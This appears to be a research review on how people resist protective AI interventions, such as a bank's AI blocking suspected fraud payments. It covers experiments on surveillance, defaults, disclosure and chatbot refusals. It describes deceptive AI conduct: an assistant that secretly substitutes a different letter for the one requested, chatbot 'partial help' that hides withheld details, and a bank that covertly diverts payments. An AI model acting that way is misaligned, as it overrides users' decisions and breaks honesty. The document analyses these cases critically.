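At least four parties could authorize a bank's AI to block payments. The customer could turn on the protection herself, as users of Singapore's Money Lock do. The bank could impose it in its terms of service. A regulator could require it of every bank. An elected parliament could pass a law authorizing it, as Singapore's did for police restriction orders.

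Each source of authority has a different weakness. A customer will find it hardest to dispute a restriction she authorized herself, but a victim who trusts her fiancé won't switch the protection on. A bank has an interest in the outcome, though the customer can move to another bank. She can't escape a regulator as easily, and she never chose it. A parliament represents her, but she may have voted for the losing side.

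Approval by an elected government doesn't guarantee acceptance. In 2017 Toronto and a sister company of Google planned to run part of the city with AI and a network of sensors. Residents and activists objected to the surveillance, and the project collapsed after three years. In the Netherlands, the government used a biased algorithm to detect benefit fraud, wrongly accused thousands of families, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Dutch case is weak evidence about procedure, because the accusations were false and people would have been angry whoever had authorized the system.

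The experiments described so far do not compare the four sources. Wuttke and colleagues varied whether humans or AI did the government's work, but the government was in charge either way. Schmelz and Bowles varied whether the government recommended vaccination or required it. In the workers' experiment, the employer set the rules throughout.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving everyone the same AI block, with the same accuracy and right of appeal, and varying only whether participants were told that they themselves, their bank, a regulator or parliament had authorized it. Because people who choose a block are likely to want one, the researchers would have to assign the self-authorized block at random among people who had agreed to it. They would also need to ask participants how accurate they thought the AI was, since someone might prefer a regulator's block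 only because she assumes that regulators make fewer mistakes.

### Whether people call legitimate whatever they already favour

Perceived legitimacy might not itself affect resistance. A customer who wants to make a payment may call a block on it unfair because it stops her, while another who is glad of the block may call the same procedure fair. If people judge this way, perceived legitimacy would predict resistance in surveys, but improving the procedure would not reduce it.

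Some evidence supports this suspicion. In the workers' experiment, everyone received a decision with little explanation and could comment on it. About 36% did, and roughly three-quarters of those had been assigned to the worse-paid task. Some complained that an algorithm could not know them personally, and others that the staff member had no idea what they could do. Workers who got the task they wanted had been through the same procedure, but fewer of them commented.

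Schmelz and Bowles raise a similar possibility about people's beliefs about whether a policy works. A keen driver who cares about the climate but hates the idea of banning cars from city centres may find it more comfortable to believe that such bans don't work. She could just as easily persuade herself that the city council had no right to impose the ban. The British experiments on doctors' advice can't rule this out either.

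The Mannheim game is the best evidence on the other side. The students had no prior opinion about a minimum of 10 points, and it cost them the same as workers in every version. Workers still reacted less badly when the minimum might have been meant for a computer or when it protected the boss's own points. Schnedler and Vadovic inferred legitimacy from how workers behaved, so the label "legitimacy" is debatable, but the circumstances of the restriction clearly affected workers' reactions in a way that their own interests can't explain.

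What people already favour does not completely determine their opinions of AI either. The American workers who had been sceptical of AI in government became more supportive after reading the positive comments, and those who had been in favour became less supportive after reading the negative ones. But the comments were about what AI does well or badly, so they could have changed workers' views of its benefits without changing their views of who is entitled to use it.

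A bank could test this by asking customers months in advance whether they would want it to block a suspicious payment, then randomly using either a fair or a curt procedure when it later blocks their payments. If people call a restriction legitimate only when they already favour it, customers who had said no would resist equally under both procedures. If Tyler is right, the fair procedure would reduce resistance even among them. But that procedure might fail with romance-scam victims, because a swindler can warn them beforehand that the bank's staff will sound kind and concerned, and tell them not to believe it.

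## Whether people resist a machine more than a human who imposes the same restriction

A bank can have either an employee or software decide to stop a customer's payment. The customer loses the same option either way, so if she resists one more than the other, the difference must come from what she thinks of them. In the British experiments on investing and dating, that difference was small compared with the effects of the benefit and of who had the final say. Other experiments have found clearer differences, but some found more resistance to the machine and others more to the human. Most of them studied surveillance or work targets, which put pressure on people without removing any options.

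### Tracking at work

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people object more when software watches them than when a person does. They first asked 107 Americans to recall a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. People remembered feeling less free under the AI and wanting to resist it more. But the two occasions may have differed in other ways. For example, someone might have compared exam-monitoring software with a considerate manager.

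The second experiment removed that problem. Small groups of students, 157 in all, met on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park. They believed either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" was monitoring them. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on attractions for the park. When the researchers asked for comments, 31% of the students who thought an AI was monitoring them criticized the surveillance, compared with 7% of those who thought it was an assistant. The students who believed they were monitored by an AI also came up with fewer attractions, 6.1 on average compared with 8.4.

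The assistant had delivered the message in person and the AI in writing, so Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people and written messages for everyone. The gaps narrowed but remained. Seven of the 60 people under the AI criticized it, while nobody criticized the assistant. People under the AI also produced fewer ideas, averaging 6.2 compared with 7.7 under the assistant. Feeling less free statistically accounted for the difference in criticism but not the difference in ideas. People may have produced fewer ideas because the AI distracted or unsettled them, which would not be resistance.

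Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, reached the opposite conclusion from five experiments with 3,499 people. In the first, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a practice test. An algorithm analysed the data in one version and a human in the other. Both versions supposedly raised performance by 65%, and about 79% of the students chose the algorithm. In the second, 215 business students compared job offers from two companies that tracked employees' conversations with electronic badges. They preferred the company where an algorithm controlled the badge, and expected to feel freer there because they would worry less about what other people thought of them.

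The table shows average answers from both sets of experiments on seven-point scales. Higher numbers mean more resistance in the first three rows and more acceptance in the rest.

| Study | Situation | Measure | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek | Remembered surveillance | Wish to resist | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| Schlund and Zitek | Imagined sales job, calls analysed to evaluate staff | Intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 |
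| Schlund and Zitek | Imagined sales job, calls analysed to help staff improve | Intention to quit | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| Raveendhran and Fast | Two job offers with badges | Likelihood of accepting | 3.54 | 2.66 |
| Raveendhran and Fast | Badge data used for personnel decisions | Acceptance of tracking | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Raveendhran and Fast | Badge data used only for feedback | Acceptance of tracking | 3.28 | 2.81 |
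| Raveendhran and Fast | Optional smartwatch in a call centre | Acceptance of tracking | 3.81 | 3.30 |

The sales-job experiment, with 814 people, suggests that reactions to an algorithm depend on its purpose. When the company analysed calls to evaluate staff, people felt less free under an algorithm than under a human. They were also somewhat more inclined to quit, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. When the company only wanted to help staff improve, neither difference was significant. A bank's block also aims to help the customer, but it resembles an evaluation in that she is stuck with it even if the software has misread her. An employee can ignore bad feedback from software.

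Purpose can't explain the whole conflict. Raveendhran and Fast also varied the purpose, and people preferred the algorithm even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions. A likelier explanation is that the human analysts had different amounts of information. In the sales job, a person who analysed a call could follow the conversation. In the badge experiments, the human analyst had only the badge's data, so he had no more information about an employee's situation than the algorithm had, but he could still think less of her.

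People also cared much more about whether they were tracked than about who tracked them. In another of Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, 82% of people liked their imagined job when the company did not track them. This fell to 47% when an algorithm tracked them and to about 41% when a person did. If blocks work the same way, a bank would gain little by switching between software and a human to impose them.

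### Minimum targets from a boss or an algorithm

The Mannheim game of bosses and workers was a version of one from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. The payoffs show why a boss might do better by leaving workers alone. If a generous worker freely gives 30 of his 120 points, the boss gets 60, because each point he gives is worth two to her. She gets nothing from a selfish worker, who keeps all his points.

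Now the boss imposes a minimum gift of 10 points. The selfish worker has to give 10, which earns her 20. If the generous worker takes offence and also gives only 10, she gets 20 from him instead of 60. When she can't tell which kind of worker she has, and s is the chance that he is selfish, the minimum pays only if

20 > 60(1 − s)

This is true when s is above two-thirds. If the minimum offended nobody, it would be worth imposing whenever there was any chance of a selfish worker. Falk and Kosfeld attributed the offence to the distrust that a minimum signals. Later experiments found that the hidden cost does not always cancel out the gain.

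An algorithm that imposes a minimum signals no such distrust, so it should cause less offence. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) tested this with 244 workers, each paired with a human boss. A worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 on-screen sliders to their midpoints. He and his boss each earned 12 points, or 6 cents, for every slider he placed correctly. Before each of five rounds, either the boss or an algorithm acting for the boss could impose a minimum. If the worker fell short of it, he earned nothing and the boss still earned the full amount.

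The minimum was 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. A worker who placed 20 would earn 240 points (€1.20) with a minimum of 4 or 13, but nothing with a minimum of 26. Workers averaged about 23 sliders in a practice round, so only the highest minimum put much of their pay at risk.

When the boss imposed a minimum, workers placed about 2.4 more sliders than when the boss imposed none. When the algorithm imposed one, there was no significant gain. The difference between these two effects was borderline (p ≈ 0.06), and it came from the workers who faced no minimum. They placed about two fewer sliders when the boss had chosen not to impose one than when the algorithm had. Workers who faced a minimum placed almost exactly as many sliders whoever had imposed it.

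This is puzzling if people repay trust with effort. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite an earlier experiment in which workers did try harder when their boss, rather than a neutral outsider, chose not to control them. Part of the explanation may be that bosses chose when to impose a minimum, so their decisions may have coincided with other differences between pairs.

Workers' feelings did not match their output. They rated the algorithm's use of a minimum as more benevolent than the boss's, 58 versus 51 on a 100-point scale. Under the easiest minimum, the algorithm's rating was 70 and the boss's was 51. Workers also said a minimum made them less motivated when it came from their boss, but not when it came from the algorithm.

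Afterwards, each worker could send his boss some of 100 new points. The researchers tripled whatever he sent, and the boss could return any amount, so sending points was a sign of trust. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found no significant difference between workers whose boss had set the minimum and workers for whom an algorithm had set it, even though bosses had no influence over the algorithm. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference, but a bank shouldn't assume that customers will blame only its software.

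The experiment provides little evidence about protective restrictions, because the minimum protected no one. A worker who fell short of it lost his pay, and the boss earned the same as she would have without it. The algorithm imposed the minimum at random, half the time, and workers knew only that it was deciding for the boss. The bank's customer might accept software blocking a payment if she thought it had detected a real danger, but these workers had no reason to think that.

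### Choosing who decides

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether they would prefer a human or an algorithm to make the decision in ten scenarios, which mostly involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. A short description of the human's expertise increased the share who preferred the human by only 3 percentage points, while a short account of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11. When people read both, it fell by 8.

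Other surveys had different results. In the preliminary results of *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), people who knew nothing about either decision-maker were split about evenly between the human and the algorithm. Consumers in *Worse Than Human?* (2022) preferred algorithms in a range of scenarios, mainly because of cost, speed and accuracy. Much of the difference probably comes from the scenarios, since people may want a human when their health is at stake and a computer when they are waiting for a loan. Experience may also matter, because people in the six-country survey who had good experiences with algorithms preferred the algorithm after reading about its data. A customer whose bank has already stopped a real fraud might therefore trust its software more than these surveys suggest.

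In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), the decisions affected people's pay. Participants earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. They then chose whether an uninvolved human or an algorithm trained on earlier participants' decisions would redistribute the earnings between them and a partner. More than 60% chose the algorithm. It was popular whether or not the human had information that could lead to favouritism, so participants don't seem to have chosen it to avoid favouritism. But people who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, perhaps because they hoped a person would give them credit for that effort or talent.

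Once participants knew the result, they were slightly more satisfied with decisions that humans had made, even when the redistribution was the same. So people can prefer an algorithm beforehand and still react a little worse to its decision. Participants' own earnings and ideas of fairness affected their satisfaction much more than whether a human or an algorithm had decided, and they reacted worst to decisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness. A bank that asks customers whether they want software or staff to check their payments may therefore learn little about how they will react when a payment is blocked.

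Redistribution also differs from protection in that one person's loss is another's gain, so it makes sense to want an impartial decision-maker. The customer is not competing with anyone for her own savings, so she may care less about impartiality than about whether the decision-maker will listen.

### Help that nobody requested

A protective block is help that the customer did not ask for, and it may imply that she can't look after her own money. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) studied this kind of insult in the workplace. They had 761 American workers imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, and others imagined being offered help they hadn't asked for. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Participants then rated how much the help threatened their self-image, for example by making them question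 their competence.

| Helper | Help they requested | Help they did not request |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from the AI or the colleague. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from both, and the AI was more threatening than the colleague only when people had asked for help. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague for help feels like part of the normal give and take between people, and that asking software doesn't. A bank's block is unrequested, so these results suggest that the customer would feel no more insulted by software than by an employee.

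In a second experiment with 571 people, an AI in PowerPoint either offered to draft the presentation or had already drafted it. Asking first did not make the unrequested help less threatening. People rated the threat at 2.93 when the AI offered and 2.84 when it had already written the draft, compared with 2.47 for help that people had requested.

All these scores were low. Participants were also less willing to accept unrequested help from ChatGPT than from the colleague, although ChatGPT's help was no more threatening. They may have had other reasons to prefer the colleague, such as expecting better work. Self-threat is therefore only part of why people turn AI down. The helpers also left participants free to do the work themselves, so the experiments can't show how self-threat would combine with losing an option.

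### Bots that remove people's words

Online moderation comes closer to a block, because it undoes what someone has done. Gu, Yin and Rai (2026), in *Psychological Reactance to the Algorithmic Management of Online Expressions*, examined more than 70,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics, with 2.89 million contributors, from 2001 to 2010. Contributors' writing tended to become more politically slanted when bots moderated content on subjects they focused on. This tendency was stronger after repeated moderation and among contributors with stronger political biases, and weaker among those with more experience of politically sensitive topics.

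The pattern fits Brehm's claim that people react more strongly when the lost freedom matters more to them. It also suggests that a customer who tries to pay every week may get angrier with each block. But the contributors whom bots moderated most may already have been growing more extreme. The study also covers only bots, so it can't show that people react worse to them than to human editors. The bots of that decade were far simpler than current AI, and they protected an encyclopedia rather than its contributors.

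*Who Why and How* compares moderation by bots and humans on Reddit, using about 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025. Users were more likely to comply and less likely to censor themselves after a bot moderated them than after a human did. They seem to resist bots less, but cases were not randomly assigned to bots and humans. The difference could arise because bots handle more of the simple violations, such as a missing label in a title, which users would find easier to fix whoever pointed them out.

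People may also resist software less because, as *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* argues, AI is often so opaque that they do not notice its restrictions. They might not notice when a shopping assistant leaves products out of its results, but they would probably notice a blocked payment unless the bank silently diverted the money.

### Less judgment and less understanding

Many of these findings make sense if people think a machine judges them less than a person would but also understands their situation less. They would then mind a machine's restriction less than a person's when the matter is embarrassing and simple, and more when the right decision depends on details that only they can explain.

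Separate evidence supports both beliefs. In Raveendhran and Fast's smartwatch experiment, people expected to feel less judged under the algorithm. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports that people in interviews and discussions in four countries saw algorithmic decisions as less flexible and less compassionate. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who tried to sit like a mannequin during exams because she feared the monitoring software would misinterpret her movements. The European crowdworkers who felt that algorithms took their work out of context trusted the system less.

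An algorithm can count sliders without understanding context, so the workers in Vienna had little reason to fear that it would misjudge them, and they saw its minimum as more benevolent than a person's. Theme-park ideas are harder to judge, and some students complained that the AI had told them to try harder while they were still thinking. When the sales company only wanted to help staff improve, a misjudgment would have done them little harm, which may be why they no longer objected to the algorithm more than to a person.

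The two beliefs could lead the bank's customer to prefer software in one month and a person in another. She may be ashamed to discuss the man with a bank employee if she has begun to suspect him, and find it easier to take the news from software. If she is sure of him, she will want to explain why, and software that gives her no chance to do so will seem stupid.

This explanation could fit almost any result. If people resist software more, one can say that they cared more about context, and if they resist it less, that they cared more about judgment. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure both beliefs before anyone faced a restriction, then predict which kinds of block people would rather have from software.

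### An experiment that would settle the question

The ideal experiment would put real money at stake and keep the protective block the same, varying only whether a person or a machine imposed it. Suppose participants earn £20 for an hour's work and can send it to traders who promise to return £30. Some traders pay and others keep the money. Before the experiment, a fraud investigator and an AI system separately review every trader. The researchers use only traders that both would block, and choose at random whose decision takes effect.

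Each participant would then read a message saying truthfully whether an investigator or an AI system had blocked her payment. The wording, delay, reasons, right of appeal and stated record of past mistakes would be the same in both cases. Some of the blocked traders would be honest, and blocking a payment to one of them would cost the participant a real £10 profit. Blocking a payment to a dishonest trader would save her £20.

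The researchers would observe whether participants complained, paid a small fee to have the block lifted, sent the money by a slower route, or moved their remaining money to an account without protection. A third group would get only a warning, from either the machine or the human, to show how much of the resistance came from losing the option. The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of the gap in intentions to quit the sales job. Schlund and Zitek's laboratory groups had 57 to 81 people.

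The researchers would also need to ask participants how accurate they thought the investigator and the AI system were. If people resisted the AI more despite thinking it equally accurate, they would be objecting to the machine itself. Laurin and colleagues' theory also allows for people to resist the AI less, since those who think nobody can argue with a computer may see its decision as more final and accept it sooner.

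A second version could test the explanation about judgment and understanding. Some participants would have private information about a trader that neither the investigator nor the AI had seen, and others would have to reveal something embarrassing to appeal. If the explanation is right, the first group should resist the AI more than they resist the investigator, and the second group should do the opposite.

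A bank could run a similar experiment with its own customers. When its software and its fraud staff both independently decided to stop a payment, the bank could choose at random which of them to name in the message to the customer. It could then compare how many customers in each group complained, closed their accounts or tried to pay the same person another way. The customers would include people in the middle of a romance scam, whom a laboratory study is unlikely to recruit.

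## Whether telling people about the intervention reduces resistance

When a bank stops a payment, it also has to decide how much to tell the customer. It can say only that it blocked the payment, add that it did so to protect her from fraud, or explain how its AI system reached the decision. For example, the system might have detected that the recipient opened his account last week and has since received money from five other customers.

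All of this counts as transparency, but she can use each piece of information differently. If she knows that a block exists, she won't blame the failed payment on a technical fault. If she knows its purpose, she can judge whether the bank means well. If she knows how the system reached its decision, she has evidence she can accept or dispute.

Researchers also use the word "transparency" in different ways. The definition in *Nudgeability* covers a nudge's presence and purpose, while the one in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* covers its purpose and how it works. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), a review of the experiments, cites a count of nine kinds of information that researchers have disclosed. Two experiments on transparency may therefore have told people quite different things.

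Telling people about an intervention could increase their resistance because, according to reactance theory, people don't defend a freedom until they notice a threat to it. The philosopher Luc Bovens similarly wrote in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". On the legitimacy view, telling people should reduce resistance, because openness is part of treating them fairly. An explanation may also change what people think they will gain. For example, participants in a study by Granulo and colleagues resisted a driving ban less after reading about its benefits to society.

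### Experiments on disclosed defaults

Most of the experiments concern defaults, the options that take effect if people do nothing. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) studied advance directives, in which people record the medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Participants filled in a hypothetical directive with the boxes already ticked, either for comfort or for prolonging life. Some learned about the defaults before they started, and others only afterwards, before filling in the form again (Hagmann, 2014, a talk on the same experiment, also titled *Warning*). The researchers also told them that other people had the opposite default, so nobody could take the ticked boxes as medical advice. The defaults still influenced choices in both groups.

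That result is about behaviour, but disclosure can change people's approval even when their behaviour stays the same. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) found in seven experiments, reported in *Ethically deployed defaults*, that disclosure did not weaken defaults but did affect how fair people thought they were. In one experiment, described in The Conversation's *Default choices have big impact*, the default steered people towards either a healthy or an indulgent drink, and telling them so made no difference to what they chose. Across the experiments, people thought a default more ethical if they had been told its purpose in advance, and they were more interested in working again with someone who had been open about it.

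Steffel and colleagues think disclosure fails to weaken defaults because people don't know how to correct for them. A default makes people think mainly of reasons to choose it, even when they know it is there. Asking people to spell out their preferences reduced the effect, as did making them choose with no default. In one exception, disclosure led people who imagined buying an apartment to choose fewer of the default luxury fittings, but not fewer of the default environmentally friendly ones. They may have suspected that the luxury default served the seller.

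In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and others tested a default with higher stakes, which gave €8 of participants' €10 fee to an environmental cause. Telling participants about the default had no significant effect on donations and did not make them feel more pressured or manipulated. Michaelsen and colleagues likewise found no effect on choices, felt autonomy or satisfaction in their own experiments, though in one, people who knew about the default found it slightly more manipulative. Telling people in advance did not change their opinion of whoever had set the default.

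Michaelsen found only one experiment with real stakes in which disclosure weakened a default. In that experiment, disclosure reduced the share of people who gave some of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

### Pooled results

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. If we picked one person who was told about the nudge and one who wasn't at random, the person who was told would follow it more closely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference.

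Even this small gain is doubtful. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, though a third raised it to 0.40. The gain disappeared when Bruns and colleagues used only studies that also had a group with no nudge. It was largest, at 0.23, in a mixed category of studies, several of which told participants that following the default would help the researchers, so some participants may have complied as a favour. In studies on health, the environment and giving to others, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.05.

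Disclosure also had no clear effect on people's feelings and opinions, such as trust, satisfaction, or the sense that the nudge threatened their freedom. Steffel and colleagues' finding about fairness is therefore not a general rule, although *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* found something similar for approval. Shoppers were much more accepting of a pre-filled, climate-friendly grocery cart if they knew about the default.

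So many studies may have found no effect partly because participants did not take in the disclosures. Michaelsen notes that in several studies, only about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had just read. Others noticed the default without being told about it, as 71% of students did in one study. In such experiments, the participants who were told about the intervention may have known about as much as those who were not.

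### Why a disclosed block is different

A disclosed default still leaves the choice open, and the disclosure even helps people avoid the default. Someone who learns that a form will donate €8 of her money can change the amount and lose nothing. When a bank discloses a block, it tells the customer exactly what she can't do, but she can't opt out, so she may have much more reason to be angry.

The comparison group would also be different, because people can overlook a default but would probably notice a failed payment. Disclosing an ordinary block therefore mostly means giving reasons for something the customer already knows about.

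Michaelsen also suggests that people may not have cared enough about most of the choices to react badly, and singles out the €8 donation as unusually costly for this research. Only two of the 23 publications that Bruns and colleagues pooled reported experiments with real consequences outside a laboratory or website, and both were about food.

People do seem to show reactance when they are told about a default they don't want. In Chew (2023), a conference poster, people who learned of a default that contradicted their preference felt more reactance than people who had no default. They were also more interested in learning how to record their own wishes, a sensible response that their reactance statistically accounted for. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the two groups faced different situations as well as different information. It is still relevant here because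 an unwelcome default is closer to having an option blocked than a welcome one is.

Thinking hard about a default can also turn people against it, as a study in the G7 countries found (*Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support*). Yet in *Defaults at Work*, a workplace experiment with adjustable desks, explaining the default made it much more effective. Setting the desks at standing height raised the share of use at that height from 1.8% to 4.9% without an explanation, and to 11.3% with one. The unexplained version also provoked reactance. Employees probably noticed that somebody had moved their desks, so the researchers were explaining a visible intervention, as a bank does when it explains a block. But an employee who disliked the setting could lower the desk.

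Asking people to imagine a disclosed block would not be enough to show how they would react to a real one. In *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, people who read about a hypothetical default expected it to make them feel less autonomous, less satisfied and more pressured. People who actually choose under a disclosed default mostly don't report these effects.

### Explaining a refusal

Chatbot refusals are closer to a block because the user does not get what she asked for. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 Americans rate 3,840 chatbot responses. Participants imagined having a harmless or a harmful reason for each question. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence.

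The chatbot either answered in full or held back in one of four ways. It refused without giving a reason (bare refusal), refused and gave a reason (explained refusal), declined but offered resources on a safer topic (redirection), or gave general information and left out the useful details without saying so (partial help). The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the published regression.

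| Response | Frustration | Seemed transparent | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial help | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Redirection | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Explained refusal | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Bare refusal | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Explaining a refusal made it seem much more transparent, closing more than half the gap between a bare refusal and a full answer. But the explanation removed only about a fifth of the extra frustration, because people were annoyed mainly at not getting their answer. If the same holds when a bank refuses a payment, customers will think better of a bank that gives reasons but still be nearly as angry.

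Partial help did better than any other kind of refusal. It was also the least honest, since Zheng and colleagues designed it to create an illusion of compliance. Participants still rated it as at least as transparent as the explained refusal, so their ratings are a poor guide to how open the chatbot actually was.

People may have liked partial help because it gave them some information, while a refusal gave them none, rather than because the chatbot hid that it was holding back. To find out which mattered, researchers would need to test a fifth way of holding back, in which the chatbot gives the same general information but admits that it has left out the details. If people liked that just as much, a chatbot could be both helpful and honest about its limits.

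The experiment has other weaknesses as evidence about protective blocks. Participants did not choose the questions and lost nothing when the chatbot refused. Most of the refusals would have protected other people, such as victims of fraud or hacking.

The content of an explanation probably matters too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 language models. Most of the models usually justified refusing by calling the request harmful, improper or illegal, and seldom cited their developer's rules. Li and colleagues warn that this could make people feel ashamed or provoked, though they did not measure users' reactions. A fraud victim might accept her bank's intervention more readily if the bank told her about complaints against the man's account than if it told her she was being reckless.

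### Blunt, polite and accidental-sounding advice

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested ways for a chatbot to tell people it disagrees with them. The 158 participants imagined planning something they had resolved not to do, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure, and told a chatbot about it. One version bluntly told them not to do it. A polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. A third version seemed to let its disapproval slip, calling a new television "less necessary" before correcting itself.

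| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Accidental slip | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |

Participants were less angry with the polite chatbot and felt less threatened by it, though some found it boring. The apparent slip provoked as much anger as bluntness. The simpler explanation is that the polite version treated the decision as the participant's, and sometimes said outright that it respected their choice. This could also be another case of people reacting better when an AI system hides what it is doing, since the chatbot made its disapproval obvious both when it was blunt and when it seemed to slip. A bank can be polite too, but it can't truthfully tell a customer that the decision is hers while it blocks her payment.

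### An open objection or a substituted letter

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) directly compared open and hidden interference. Each of 360 Americans imagined having put $10,000 into a start-up. With an AI assistant, they wrote and sent a letter urging others to invest. After the start-up's main backer withdrew $6,000, all the participants decided to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment.

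The assistant responded differently in each of six groups. In the first, it wrote the cancellation letter. In three others, it first objected by reminding participants of their own earlier reasons for investing, questioning the decision without mentioning those reasons, or openly resisting the request. In the fifth, it asked whether participants wanted to hear its view. In the groups where it objected or asked, participants could get the cancellation letter immediately by repeating the instruction. In the sixth, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Participants could read the whole letter before sending it.

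| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent the suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Asked whether to give its view | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted the request | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Questioned the decision | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Cited the person's earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Substituted a different letter | 12% | 75% | 13% |

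Open objections stopped many people from acting, but everyone who did act sent the letter they had asked for. The substitution hardly changed how many people sent a letter, but most of them sent the wrong one. They also noticed little interference, scoring the substitution 2.57 on a seven-point scale of how much the assistant had questioned their decision. Obeying scored almost the same (2.52), while the open approaches scored between 4.02 and 5.00.

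Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend. Not all of them had been manipulated into it, because 43% of people whose assistant obeyed also ended up preferring suspension. The other 11 said they still wanted to cancel, which contradicted the letter they had sent. Yang asked only after they had sent it, so these 11 may have missed the change, or noticed it and reconsidered later.

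The participants had no real money at stake, and the researchers had scripted every reply. People might read a letter about their own savings more carefully. The assistant was also defending the participants' earlier opinion more than protecting them from a known danger. But the substitution works much like the bank's silent diversion, because in both cases the person believes she has carried out her decision when somebody else's takes effect.

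### Hidden restrictions and what happens on discovery

These experiments raise the uncomfortable possibility that a system meets less resistance if it hides its restrictions. People can also fail to notice when a system makes an option harder to choose. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), people felt very slightly *more* in control when a website obstructed one of their two choices. An operator who judged a protective AI by the number of complaints would therefore have a reason to hide its restrictions.

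However, people sometimes discover an intervention they weren't told about. In experiments by Steffel and colleagues and by Michaelsen and colleagues, participants who learned afterwards about a default thought worse of whoever had set it. Those defaults concerned small matters, and participants in the advance-directive experiment could still revise their answers. A customer whose bank has diverted her savings would learn that she had lost her choice and that the bank had lied to her. Chatbot users have protested after discovering that a company had switched them to a different model without telling them.

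Whether secrecy reduces resistance overall depends on how many people find out. Suppose 30 in 100 customers would leave a bank that openly blocked their payment, and 80 in 100 would leave one that they caught diverting it. If q is the share who find out, secrecy loses the bank fewer customers only if

80q < 30

This is true when q is below 37.5%. In a romance scam, q would probably be far higher, because the man is waiting for the money and will soon ask where it is. A chatbot that leaves details out of a response runs less risk of discovery, since the user may never see a fuller answer.

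The calculation also leaves out customers the bank never restricted. If they hear about the diversion, they have reason to doubt every "transfer complete" message. The figure of 80 is a guess, because no experiment seems to have measured how people react when they discover a hidden block on something they cared about.

### Correcting mistakes

Telling people about an intervention can be useful even where it makes them angrier, because they often have information that the system lacks. Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 payments, of which 800 would have gone to swindlers and 200 to honest people such as a customer's nephew. If the bank diverts the payments secretly, it may hear no complaints for a while, and all 200 honest payments fail. If it tells customers, perhaps 400 of the victims and 150 of the others will complain. The bank can then investigate these 550 complaints and release the payments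 it stopped by mistake. It also learns roughly how often its system is wrong.

To respond to a blocked payment, a customer needs to know why the bank blocked it. If the bank tells her it is worried because the recipient's account is new, she can explain that her nephew has just moved to Britain and opened it. She can't do this if the bank mentions only "security reasons". Explaining exactly how the system scores every payment is riskier, since swindlers could use the details to avoid detection. A bank could give the customer the evidence about her own payment and let a regulator examine the rest.

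In Yang's experiment, the assistant substituted a letter that suspended an investment instead of cancelling it. People could get the right letter by pointing out that this one did not cancel the investment. If they complained only about its tone or wording, the assistant edited the sentences but kept the suspension. Yang recommends that an assistant tell the user, outside the document itself, about any important departure from their instructions and get their explicit approval. Otherwise, users have to check everything they asked the assistant to do.

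An appeal helps only if someone who can lift the block hears it in time. A clear explanation and a review on Monday do little for a customer with a real emergency tonight. The reviewer also has to judge whether the customer is right, which is difficult when someone who trusts a swindler argues as sincerely as someone who trusts a nephew.

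## Whether consent, a vote or an override reduces resistance

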